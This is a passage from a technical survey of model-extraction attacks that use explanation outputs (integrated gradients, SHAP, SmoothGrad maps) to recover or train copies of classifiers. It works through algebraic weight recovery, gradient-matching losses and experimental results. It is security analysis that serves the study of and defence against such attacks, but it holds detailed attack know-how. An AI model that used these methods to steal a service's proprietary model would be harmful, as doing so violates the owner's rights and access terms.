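Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, so a service that follows the paper explains probabilities. For a logistic regression, the raw score $z$ changes at a constant rate along the line from $r$ to $x$, and the integral has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = w_i(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{p_x - p_r}{z_x - z_r}.$$

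Here $p_x$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities at the input and the reference, and $z_x$ and $z_r$ are the corresponding raw scores. The attacker receives $p_x$ with the answer. The attributions add up to $p_x - p_r$ by completeness, so the attacker can subtract their sum from $p_x$ to get $p_r$. Applying the inverse sigmoid to both probabilities gives $z_x$ and $z_r$, so the attacker can compute the fraction and divide by it.

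For the applicant $(1, 2, 2)$, the probability is 0.622 and the attributions add up to 0.245, so the reference has a probability of 0.378. The raw scores are $0.5$ for the applicant and $-0.5$ for the reference, so the difference in probability divided by the difference in raw score is $0.245$. Dividing the attributions by this fraction gives $(1, -1, 1)$, the attributions the service would have given for the raw score.

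| Explanation for the applicant $(1, 2, 2)$ | Income | Debt | Job tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, either method | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability, integrated gradients | 0.245 | −0.245 | 0.245 |
| Probability, SHAP with one reference input | 0.228 | −0.212 | 0.228 |

The last row shows that the trick doesn't work for SHAP values. Adding income to a set changes the probability by different amounts depending on which other features are present, because the sigmoid is steeper near 0.5 than elsewhere. Treating the SHAP values like integrated gradients would give the weights $(1.86, -0.86, 0.47)$ instead of $(2, -1, 0.5)$. The attacker still has as many equations as unknowns and can look for a numerical solution, but equal counts don't guarantee that the solution is unique.

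Integrated gradients have an advantage over raw gradients where the model is confident, because the attacker divides by the fraction in the formula above instead of by $f(1-f)$. At a probability of 0.9999, with the lender's reference, the fraction is 0.064, while $f(1-f)$ is about 0.0001. If the probability itself is precise, rounding the attributions to three decimals causes an error of roughly 0.01 in the weight of a feature one unit from its reference, compared with up to 5 for raw gradients.

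For a softmax model the fraction becomes a matrix with one row and one column per class:

$$C_{kj} = \int_0^1 p_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - p_j)\,d\alpha.$$

An attacker who has the explanations for all classes knows the probabilities at both ends of the line. The differences between raw scores change linearly along it, so one input is enough for the attacker to compute $C$ numerically and solve for the weights, up to the usual shift common to all classes.

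### Integrated gradients of any model

Let $x(t) = r + t(x - r)$, the point that lies a fraction $t$ of the way from the reference to the input, or beyond the input if $t > 1$. Changing the variable of integration in the definition gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x(t)) = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^t \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x(\beta))\,d\beta.$$

As $t$ grows, the integral grows at a rate equal to the gradient at its upper end. Two answers at nearby points on the same ray therefore give the gradient at the input:

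$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \approx \frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x(1+\epsilon)) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{\epsilon\,(x_i - r_i)}.$$

For example, let $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with the reference at the origin. At $(1, 2)$ the attributions are $(1, 1)$, and at $(1.01, 2.02)$ they are $(1.0201, 1.0201)$. Dividing the increase in each attribution, 0.0201, by $0.01$ and then by the matching coordinate of $(1, 2)$ gives $(2.01, 1.005)$, close to the true gradient $(2, 1)$. So two queries to a service that returns exact integrated gradients are enough to estimate one gradient, and an attack that needs 1,218 gradients would need 2,436 queries.

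The attacker has to know the reference, but can test a guess with one query. If the reference is a black image, every attribution for a black image is zero, and for most models a wrong guess would produce some nonzero attributions. The step also requires a single reference. Bilodeau and colleagues define a general form that averages over many references, and moving an input along the ray from one reference takes it off the rays from the others.

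Approximating the integral causes more trouble. Consider $f(x) = \max(x - 1, 0)$ with the reference 0 and a service that averages the gradient at 100 points. At $x = 2.2$, 55 of the 100 points lie above 1, so the service returns $2.2 \times 0.55 = 1.21$ instead of 1.2. At $x = 2.201$ there are still 55 such points, so the slope calculated from the two answers is 0.55, while the true slope is 1. A small step gives only the average gradient over the 100 points. A large step works better, since the answer at $x = 3.2$ is 2.208 and the calculated slope from 2.2 to 3.2 is 0.998. But in a network with many units, a large step probably crosses other boundaries.

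But the same approximation also gives the attacker a new signal. The answer divided by $x_i - r_i$ is an average of $m$ gradients. In a ReLU network, this average stays constant until one of the $m$ points crosses a unit's boundary, then jumps by the unit's weight vector divided by $m$. In principle, an attacker could find these jumps by binary search, as with raw gradients. However, each unit may cause up to $m$ jumps along a line, and if $m = 100$, each jump is only a hundredth as large as in the raw gradient.

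### ReLU networks without biases

For one class of networks the approximation does no harm and one answer is enough. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number leaves every unit on or off as it was. The gradient is therefore the same at every point between the origin and the input. With the reference at zero, the integral is an average of identical values, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

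This holds for any number of layers. In the two-layer example $f(x) = 3\max(x_1, 0) - 2\max(x_2, 0)$, the gradient at $(2, 1)$ is $(3, -2)$ and the attributions are $(6, -2)$. Dividing each attribution by its input recovers the gradient, and adding the two attributions gives the score, 4, because the output at the origin is zero.

The target model in the theorem of Milli and colleagues has this form. Their algorithm queries points on a random line, whose coordinates are almost certainly all nonzero, so the attacker can divide by them. The sums of the attributions give the scores needed to determine the signs. Their bound on the number of queries therefore applies unchanged to integrated gradients.

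If the service explains a sigmoid probability instead of the raw output, the conversion for logistic regression still works, because the raw score changes linearly along the ray. The reference has a probability of exactly 0.5, so the attacker doesn't need the service to return the score. At $(2, 1)$ the service returns the explanation $(0.723, -0.241)$. Its entries sum to 0.482, so the probability is 0.982 and the raw score is 4. Multiplying the explanation by $4/0.482$ gives $(6, -2)$ again.

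Rounding causes more trouble here than with raw gradients. Among 784 features drawn from a standard normal distribution, the one closest to zero is typically about 0.002 in magnitude. Dividing an attribution rounded to three decimals by 0.002 can produce an error of 0.25 in that entry of the gradient. The attacker should compare two gradients only on features well away from zero, and recover the remaining weights from other inputs.

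Most real networks have biases. Even if a network has none, a service may subtract the average brightness from each pixel before the first layer, which has the same effect as adding biases and moves a black image away from the origin. In either case, the attacker must use two answers per gradient. A ReLU has no derivative at its boundary, but this affects the integral only if a stretch of the line runs along a boundary, which a randomly chosen input avoids. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, also show that the attributions for a network with ReLU and max units coincide with those for its softplus approximations, which have no kinks.

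### SHAP and additive models

An additive model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. A curve for age and a curve for income, added together, would be one. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, note that additive models with few interactions often achieve competitive accuracy on tabular data. They prove that SHAP values recover such a model's curves, however strongly the features depend on each other, if the service uses the simpler version of $v$. The formula is

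$$\mathrm{SHAP}_i(x) = f_i(x_i) - \mathrm{E}[f_i(X_i)],$$

where the second term is the curve's average over the background data. Integrated gradients give the same result with $f_i(r_i)$ as the second term.

Each answer gives one point on every feature's curve. If a model has 20 features that take 100 values each, 100 answers trace all 20 curves completely, and $\phi_0$ supplies the constant. With scores alone, an attacker would need $20 \times 99 + 1 = 1{,}981$ queries, one for each unknown number. Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP to explanations that also give values to groups of up to $n$ features, and prove that these recover models with interactions among up to $n$ features. A service that offered these richer explanations would expose a wider range of models.

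Outside this class, taking the difference between two answers no longer gives the gradient. Suppose the attacker changes only feature $i$. In each term of the SHAP formula only $v(S \cup \{i\})$ depends on $x_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{SHAP}_i}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\;\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x_{S \cup \{i\}}, X_{\text{rest}}\bigr)\right].$$

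The weights add up to 1, so the result is an average of the model's slope over mixtures in which feature $i$ and the features in $S$ come from the input and the rest come from the background. In an additive model, the slope for feature $i$ is the same in every mixture, so the average equals the slope at the input. The attacker can also change all features at once, since no feature's curve depends on the others. In other models, the input itself has a weight of only $1/d$ in the average, which is 1/784 for a 784-pixel image.

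Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley rule on $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with the reference at the origin. Integrated gradients attribute the whole change to the first feature, $(1, 0)$, while the Shapley rule gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but integrated gradients are better for copying the model. The function is a bias-free ReLU network, $x_1 - \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, so its gradient is constant along the ray from the origin through the input, and dividing the integrated gradients by the input gives the true gradient, $(1, 0)$. The derivatives of the SHAP values with respect to their own features are $(0.5, 0)$, because they average the first feature's slope of 1 when $x_2 = 3$ with its slope of 0 when $x_2$ takes its reference value. Dividing the change in each SHAP value along the ray by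 the change in its feature also gives the wrong slopes, 0.5 and 0.17.

Bordt and von Luxburg make the stronger general claim that SHAP values depend on the coordinates of the input but not on its neighbourhood, and so have no relation to the gradient there. The attacker could make the average exact by setting all other features to their reference values, but the SHAP value would then be just $f(x) - f(r)$, which two score queries would also give.

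A SHAP query still gives at least as much information as a score query, because the explanation adds up to the score. All the attacks that recover networks from precise scores therefore work on a service that returns SHAP values. The other $d - 1$ numbers are weighted sums of the model's outputs at mixtures of input and background, so they also contain information about the model's weights. But extracting that information takes more than subtraction, and the proofs for gradient queries do not cover SHAP values.

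### Sampling error

Services rarely compute SHAP values exactly, because the formula has $2^{d-1}$ terms per feature. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that exact computation is #P-hard, which researchers consider even harder than NP-hard, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys the alternatives. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, picks random sets $S$, computes the output $v(S)$ for each and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets and 100 background samples in their experiments on tabular data.

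Sampling the sets causes no error for a linear or additive model, because each feature adds a fixed amount to $v(S)$ whenever it is present. The regression therefore fits perfectly, and any sufficiently large selection of sets gives the same coefficients. The background data can still cause an error. If the service draws 100 fresh background samples for every query, each average $m_i$ varies by a tenth of the feature's standard deviation, and the difference between two answers varies by about $0.14$ standard deviations times the weight. If the two inputs are ten standard deviations apart in each feature, the weights have errors of about 1.4 per cent. A service that always uses the same background sample adds no such error, because the averages cancel in the difference.

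For other models, sampling hurts the attacker much more. If two answers have independent errors of size $\tau$, a slope estimated from them with a step of 0.01 has an error of about $141\tau$. Averaging repeated answers reduces this error only slowly. Sampling does not affect the sum of the values, because Kernel SHAP forces its estimates to add up to the exact difference in output. An attacker who only needs scores can therefore ignore the noise in the individual values.

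Image services often reduce the detail as well. Bilodeau and colleagues followed the documentation of the standard SHAP software, which hides pixels in groups because there are too many sets of single pixels. If a linear model takes 784 pixels and the explainer groups them into 49 blocks of 16, each answer contains 49 numbers instead of 784, so an attacker who knows the values that replace the hidden pixels needs 16 answers instead of one.

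### Why the impossibility theorems do not prevent copying

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to contradict these recoveries. Under mild conditions, a user given integrated-gradients or SHAP values cannot do better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves near the input. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including these two. "Linear" means that in an additive model each feature gets the attribution that its own curve would get alone.

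The precise statement concerns a choice between two hypotheses. Fix an input $x$, a feature $j$ and an interval around $x_j$. Let $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ be two ways in which the output could change as feature $j$ moves through the interval, for example rising and falling. A test looks at the attribution for $x$ and decides between them, perhaps with the help of a random number. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that follow $g^{(0)}$, that it decides for $g^{(0)}$. Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for $g^{(1)}$. By the theorem, every such test satisfies

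$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, which is the best possible trade-off. The theorem assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the interval and that the class of models can combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight pieces of any slope outside it, as large enough ReLU networks can.

The proof uses the attribution's dependence on the reference. Take one feature, with reference 0 and input 1. The first model falls from 1 at $x = 0$ to 0.8 at $x = 0.8$ and then rises with slope 1. The second rises from 1 to 1.2 over the same stretch and then falls with slope $-1$. Both models output 1 at the reference and at the input, so the feature's attribution is 0 in both. An applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether to raise or lower this feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any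 attribution value, some model has both.

An attacker is in a different position, first because the theorem covers only a single answer. At $x = 1.1$ the first model gets an attribution of $0.1$ and the second gets $-0.1$, so a second query tells them apart. The proof's counterexamples are additive models, and many SHAP answers together recover the curves of such models in full. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend repeated queries as the reliable way to answer such questions. For models whose output can change only at a limited rate $L$, they prove that $n$ evaluations detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ over an interval of length $\delta$ with sensitivity $1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^n$ and no false alarms. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations reach 92 per cent sensitivity for one feature, but ten features at once need roughly 20,000.

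Second, an attacker who knows what kind of model the service uses can rule out the counterexamples. A linear model cannot bend at 0.8, and neither can a ReLU network without biases, which in one dimension can bend only at zero. The paper makes the same exception for linear models, which most attribution methods identify correctly.

One of their examples shows that the same attribution can mislead a user about the model's slope and reveal the model's parameter. They consider models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and prove that for certain references the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of cases. Take $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and background data with mean 0 and mean square 0.75. The attribution is $-0.75$, although raising $x$ increases the output. Since the attribution equals $0.25a - 1$, anyone who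 knows the form of the model and the background data can solve for $a$ and recover the whole function from this one attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested in experiments whether training produces models simple enough for the attributions to be informative. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test examples per data set, they used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, both within 10 per cent of the feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on images. These results measure how well a user can interpret one attribution, so they are weak evidence about how well an attacker can combine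 many. Raw gradients failed on images, for example, but an attacker can recover a two-layer ReLU network exactly from enough of them.

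## Experiments that train a copy on predictions and explanations

None of the exact methods described so far can recover an image classifier with millions of weights. An attacker can instead train a copy to match the target's predictions. Security researchers were already doing this with labels and scores when Milli and colleagues added the target's input gradients to the training objective.

### The joint loss

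The attacker sends a set of images and stores the score $f(x)$ and the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ for each. Training then adjusts the weights of the copy $g$ to make this loss small:

$$\ell(x) = \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla g(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, H\bigl(f(x), g(x)\bigr).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two input gradients. In the second, $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the copy gives the same probabilities as the target. $\lambda$ sets how much the scores count. The attacker needs the second term because two functions with the same gradient everywhere can still differ by a constant. Dropping the first term leaves the score-only attack, which Milli and colleagues used as their baseline.

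Reducing the first term requires differentiating through a gradient. Each training step runs an image through the copy and computes $\nabla g(x)$ with a backward pass. It then differentiates the mismatch, which depends on $\nabla g(x)$, with respect to every weight. To do this, training software records the first backward pass as if it were part of the network and runs a second backward pass through the whole recording.

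Suppose a copy $g(x) = a\max(bx, 0)$ starts with weights $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $x = 1$ the target returns a gradient of 3, and the copy's gradient is $ab = 2$, so the first term is $(2-3)^2 = 1$. Its derivative is $2(ab-3)b = -4$ for $a$ and $2(ab-3)a = -2$ for $b$. A step of size 0.1 against these derivatives gives $a = 1.4$ and $b = 2.2$, and the copy's gradient becomes 3.08.

If the unit also had a bias $c$, making it $\max(bx + c, 0)$, its gradient would still be $ab$ wherever the unit is on. A small change in $c$ would leave the first term unchanged, so training could adjust $c$ only through the score term. The same holds for all hidden biases of a ReLU network when the service explains raw scores.

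The loss does not depend on the target's architecture, so the target only has to answer queries. The copy can be any model that software can differentiate with respect to both its inputs and its weights. The method does not guarantee an accurate copy, because training can stall at weights that fit badly, and even a perfect fit on the queried images proves little about the fit on other images.

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, studied the same kind of loss as a way to train networks with less data. They prove that for any finite set of inputs, and any values and gradients assigned to them, some ReLU network reproduces those values and gradients exactly. Some network could therefore match the target on every query and also give invented answers at a thousand other inputs. So only experiments can show whether a trained copy resembles its target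 away from the queries.

### Savings on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Milli and colleagues divided each data set into three parts. They trained the target model on 50,000 labelled MNIST digits or 40,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker drew queries at random from a separate pool of 10,000 unlabelled images. They tested the copy's accuracy on another 10,000 labelled images.

The MNIST targets were a logistic regression, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and a small convolutional network with two convolutional and two dense layers. The CIFAR-10 targets were the same convolutional network and two standard deep classifiers with millions of weights, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Each copy had the same architecture as its target. The experiments compared training on scores alone, on scores with raw gradients, and on scores with SmoothGrad maps.

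Gradients saved more queries when the target model was simpler. On MNIST, the copy of the logistic regression matched the original after one gradient query instead of about 1,000 score queries, close to the 784 expected from the algebra. The network with one hidden layer took about a hundredth as many queries with gradients as with scores. The copy of the convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy with either 10 gradient queries or 1,000 score queries. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 score queries. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy by a factor of about ten.

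Some of these copies were much less accurate than the models they imitated. Convolutional networks usually classify about 99 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, so a copy at 95 per cent makes roughly five times as many mistakes. VGG11 and ResNet-18 usually exceed 90 per cent on CIFAR-10. The tenfold saving therefore applies to a mediocre copy and could be larger or smaller for a good one.

Milli and colleagues measured the copy's accuracy rather than its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the target. Accuracy is a good stand-in for fidelity on MNIST but a weaker one on CIFAR-10. If a target classifies 99 per cent of MNIST digits correctly and its copy classifies 95 per cent correctly, the two must agree on between 94 and 96 per cent of them. If a CIFAR-10 target is 90 per cent accurate and its copy is 75 per cent accurate, they could agree on anywhere between 65 and 85 per cent of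 photographs.

### Counting numbers instead of queries

A gradient answer contains many more numbers than a score answer, so comparing query counts doesn't show whether the attacker benefits from the gradients themselves or from receiving more numbers. The table counts the numbers the attacker receives, including the ten probabilities that come with every gradient. A gradient map has 784 values for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

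| Target | Gradient queries | Numbers, if each returns one map | Numbers, if each returns ten maps | Score queries | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1 | 794 | 7,850 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10 | 7,940 | 78,500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100 | 308,200 | 3,073,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Each query to the MNIST convolutional network probably returned a map for every class, as the one-query copy of the logistic regression already suggested. Ten digits drawn at random leave out three or four of the ten classes on average. Maps of only the predicted classes would contain little about the missing digits, so a copy trained on them could hardly reach 95 per cent. With all ten maps, even a picture of a 3 shows which pixels count towards a 7. If each query returned only one map, the two attackers received similar amounts of data,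 and the hundredfold reduction in queries came mostly from packing more numbers into each answer.

In that case, the attacker with gradients received about eight times as many numbers on MNIST, and about 30 times as many on CIFAR-10, as the attacker with scores. Per number received, gradients were less useful than scores, probably because a gradient describes the target only near one image, while the same quantity of scores covers many images.

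Needing fewer queries still helps an attacker when the service limits the number of requests. But a service that explained only the predicted class would return about a tenth as much per query as one that returned all ten maps. Milli and colleagues did not test such a service, and the reduction in queries would probably be smaller there than the hundredfold they found.

Gradients also reduced the number of queries by less than the proofs might suggest. In the experiments, one gradient query replaced about 100 score queries for the convolutional networks and about ten for VGG11 and ResNet-18. For exact recovery, one gradient can replace $d + 1$ scores, which is 785 on MNIST and 3,073 on CIFAR-10. Czarnecki and colleagues use the same count to explain why matching gradients reduces the data needed. A separate linear piece in $d$ dimensions takes $d+1$ values to determine, or one value with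 its gradient. They caution that the pieces of a real network share weights, so the count is only a guide.

An attacker who sees only scores does better to query different images than to estimate gradients. Estimating ten gradients on MNIST one feature at a time would take 7,850 score queries, but 1,000 scores on different images gave an equally accurate copy.

There is a cheaper way for such an attacker to learn about gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, show that training a copy on noisy inputs implicitly matches its gradients to the target's. Let $D = f - g$ be the difference between the target and the copy, and add noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $s$ to every feature. If both models are linear over the range of the noise, the average squared difference is

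$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[D(x+\varepsilon)^2\bigr] = D(x)^2 + s^2\,\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla g(x) \rVert^2.$$

The second part is the gradient term of the joint loss. Each noisy query measures the mismatch along only one random direction, so the attacker needs many queries to get the information in a single gradient. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) suggests replacing the random directions with directions computed from the target's gradients, and conjectures that this takes far fewer samples.

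In Milli and colleagues' experiments, the score-only attackers sent clean images. Adding noise might have improved their copies and narrowed the gap, but using the extra queries on new images might have helped more.

### The wrong architecture

Attackers may not know what kind of model they are copying, so Milli and colleagues repeated the experiment with mismatched pairs. When the one-hidden-layer network copied the MNIST logistic regression, gradients reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of about 100, compared with about 1,000 when the copy was also a logistic regression. When the logistic regression copied the one-hidden-layer network, the reduction was only tenfold at first. A logistic regression has the same raw-score gradient at every input, so it cannot reproduce a gradient that changes from one image to the next. The one-hidden-layer and convolutional networks showed the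 same pattern, and results were better when the more complex model was the copy.

This suggests that an attacker should choose a complex copy, but the results for deep networks fit this rule less well. Gradients still saved a factor of about ten when VGG11 copied ResNet-18, but helped very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG11. Milli and colleagues acknowledged that they had no clear way to say which network is more complex. Two networks that classify equally well can have quite different gradients, so the original's gradients could be hard to match with a copy that has a different structure.

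The attacker can try several architectures without sending more queries, because every copy can train on the same stored answers. Testing the copies on answers held out from training would show which one best predicts the target's outputs.

### Random noise as queries

In another set of runs, the attacker had no images from the task and sent random noise instead, drawing every pixel from a standard normal distribution. With scores alone, the copy of the MNIST convolutional network learned nothing useful until it had 10,000 answers, and then reached 71 per cent accuracy. With gradients, it reached 84 per cent after ten queries. On CIFAR-10, the copy of the convolutional network reached 50 per cent with ten gradient queries and 11 per cent, about the same as guessing, with 10,000 score queries.

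Milli and colleagues report that, when the attacker queries an MNIST model with noise, gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of at least 1,000, a larger reduction than with real images. But this compares a poor copy with a nearly useless one. The better copy's accuracy of 84 per cent is 11 points below what the attacker got from ten real digits, and a plain logistic regression trained on labelled digits usually does better. The runs show that gradients partly make up for the lack of suitable images, because they still show which pixels matter to each class when the target's probabilities on noise contain little about what distinguishes one digit from another.

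About half of the pixel values in such queries are negative, so a service that accepts only valid images would reject or change the queries. The next section describes later attacks that train a generator to produce better inputs.

### SmoothGrad and other processed maps

SmoothGrad defeats the binary search for change points in a two-layer network, but Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between copies trained on raw gradients and copies trained on SmoothGrad maps. The search depends on sharp jumps in the gradient, while training only needs maps that differ in useful ways between a good copy and a bad one.

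The noise that Milli and colleagues used makes their MNIST result less informative than it sounds. They chose the noise that produced the clearest maps, which for MNIST had a standard deviation 1,000 times that of the data. Smilkov and colleagues had recommended noise of about 70 per cent of the range of pixel values for MNIST, which is roughly 400 times weaker. Noise as strong as Milli and colleagues report leaves hardly anything of the original digit, so the service returns nearly the same kind of average whatever image the attacker sends. Such maps still helped, which suggests that the service explained raw scores, because probabilities would be so close to 0 or 1 at those inputs that their gradients would vanish.

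The CIFAR-10 runs used noise equal to the standard deviation of the data, which is much closer to normal practice, and also showed no loss. But no noise level gave a clear map for VGG11 or ResNet-18, so these explanations would have been of little use to an honest user. All the runs averaged over ten noisy copies of each input instead of the 50 Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient. Milli and colleagues argue that this should have made copying harder, since the maps were noisier. They expected strong enough noise to eventually hurt the copy, but did not reach that point.

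Processing the explanations can also give the attacker a training goal that no copy can fully meet. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that no smooth function can come arbitrarily close, throughout a region, to both the values of one function and a set of vectors that isn't that function's gradient. A copy therefore can't fully match the model's scores while its raw gradient fully matches the SmoothGrad maps. An attacker who knows the explanation method can avoid this by applying the same processing to the copy's gradient before comparing it with the explanations.

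Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, designed an attack that trains a copy on the target's predictions and explanations to help find inputs that fool the target. They assume that the attacker knows how the service produces its explanations, and they compute the copy's explanation from the copy's gradient. Their loss on the predictions uses only the target's label, and penalises the copy when its highest-scoring class differs from the target's.

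They also studied extraction with six explanation methods and report a large reduction in queries. The reduction was greater for explanations with a larger mean square value (the average of the map's squared entries). This fits logistic regression, where the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Two maps with tiny entries are close to each other even if their models differ, so training the copy to match them improves it little.

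### Evidence from distillation

Developers often use distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, usually to get a smaller or faster model. The training is the same as in copying, except that the developer owns the target and can compute any gradient. Distillation experiments therefore show how much gradient matching can help when access to the target is unrestricted.

Czarnecki and colleagues distilled networks that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The targets had three convolutional and two dense layers, and the smaller copies had two convolutional layers and one dense layer. They trained the copies on various fractions of 100,000 recorded game states and tested them on separate episodes. They measured fidelity directly, by how often the copy's preferred action differed from the target's.

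Copies trained on both gradients and action probabilities agreed with their targets more often than copies trained on action probabilities alone, especially when training data were scarce. The gain was small on Pong, which the paper attributes to a peculiarity of the game's best strategy. Milli and colleagues did not measure agreement, and these results partly fill that gap. They also show that gradients can help even when the copy has a different and smaller architecture.

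The simpler experiments in "Sobolev Training for Neural Networks" show when matching gradients can make a copy worse. Networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each were trained to reproduce seven standard test functions from 20, 100 or 10,000 points. On six of the seven, adding gradients greatly reduced the error, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With few points, the gradients reflected the nearest bump and not the overall shape, and the network did worse than one trained on values alone. With enough points, the gradients helped there too. A target whose gradient changes sharply between similar images could mislead a copy in the same way.

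Gradient matching can also transfer properties that accuracy tests don't measure. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) describes training a student network to have input gradients like its teacher's, so that the student gains the teacher's resistance to small, deliberate changes to the input. These are gradients of the training loss with respect to the pixels. For an image whose true class is $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y$ and its gradient is $-\nabla p_y / p_y$, which an attacker can compute if a service returns the probability and the gradient map for class $y$. A thief might copy a network's robustness along with its accuracy, though this would depend on how well the gradients match.

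### Later image studies

Milli and colleagues compared the number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy. Later studies more often fix the number of queries and report how many points of accuracy the explanations add. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Yan, Hou and colleagues, *Towards explainable model extraction attacks* (2022), as a relatively clean comparison. The attack trains a copy to predict the target's answers and reproduce its explanations at the same time, and the baseline uses the same design without the explanations. Across four explanation methods, the explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on the 100-class CIFAR-100.

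These gains were larger on the harder data sets, whereas the reduction in queries measured by Milli and colleagues shrank for more complex networks. Both findings can be true because a copy of an MNIST classifier soon gets nearly every digit right, so explanations can add little accuracy even if they greatly reduce the number of queries needed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy climbs slowly with more queries, so a modest reduction in queries can correspond to a gain of many points when the number of queries is fixed.

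A gain of nine points also shows that explanations remain useful with more complex images, but not how many queries they would save. Estimating the savings would require the accuracy of both copies at many query budgets, and Oksuz and colleagues recommend that studies report agreement with the target at many budgets too.

In a second study, *Explanation leaks* (2023), Yan, Huang and colleagues combined predictions with maps of feature importance. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that the method works both with gradients and with explanations made by perturbing the input. The gains were again largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Explanation leaks* also covered targets that return no explanations, where the attacker computes them instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this version kept part of the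 advantage.

One way for an attacker to produce such a map is to cover parts of an image in turn and record how far the target's score falls. Dividing a 32-by-32 photograph into 64 blocks of 16 pixels would take 65 score queries, one for the whole image and one for each covered version. Alternatively, the attacker can train a first copy and take its gradients, which requires no further queries. Those gradients can't contain anything about the target beyond the answers the attacker already has, so any improvement must come from how they guide the training.

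A service that stops returning explanations therefore removes only part of the benefit measured in the study. Some of the benefit credited to explanations in such experiments may also not come from information that the service disclosed. A fair baseline would give an attacker without explanations the same number of queries and let them compute their own maps. Magara and colleagues found that careful baselines removed the gain from SHAP and LIME rankings on tabular models, though they caution that the result may not extend to neural targets.

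### Larger and newer models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Oksuz and colleagues surveyed the literature up to August 2026, and all 13 extraction studies they cover concern images, tables or graphs. The largest image network they name is ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18 from 2015. They describe coverage of text and language models as sparse.

*How explanations leak the decision logic* (2025), by Ma, Feng and colleagues, tests joint training on graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules from their atoms and bonds. The attack trains the copy to align its explanations with the target's, and uses the explanations to create more training graphs. On NCI109, a collection of chemical compounds, it raised fidelity by 11.59 points over an attack that used predictions alone. The gain varied with the architecture and the explanation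 method. Because the attack changes both the loss and the training data, this figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from aligning the explanations.

The size of the answers becomes an obstacle for larger models. A classifier with 1,000 classes that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150 million derivatives per image, or roughly 600 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. The service needs one backward pass per class to compute them all. If it returns only the map for the predicted class, the answer shrinks to 150,528 numbers.

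In distillation, Czarnecki and colleagues avoid matching the gradient of every output. At each step they draw a random weighting of the outputs and match only the gradient of the weighted sum, which takes one backward pass through each network. The developer of both models can do this easily, but an outsider could do it only if the service let users choose which combination of outputs to explain.

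A language model has one output for each word piece in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) describes full gradient matching as impractical in real problems of this kind and proposes a loss based on a single number instead. Text adds another difficulty. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the gradient exists only with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. An attacker who can send only text can't choose those numbers freely, and would need to know or learn the target's embeddings to compare the target's gradients with those of a copy.

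## Experiments with generated inputs

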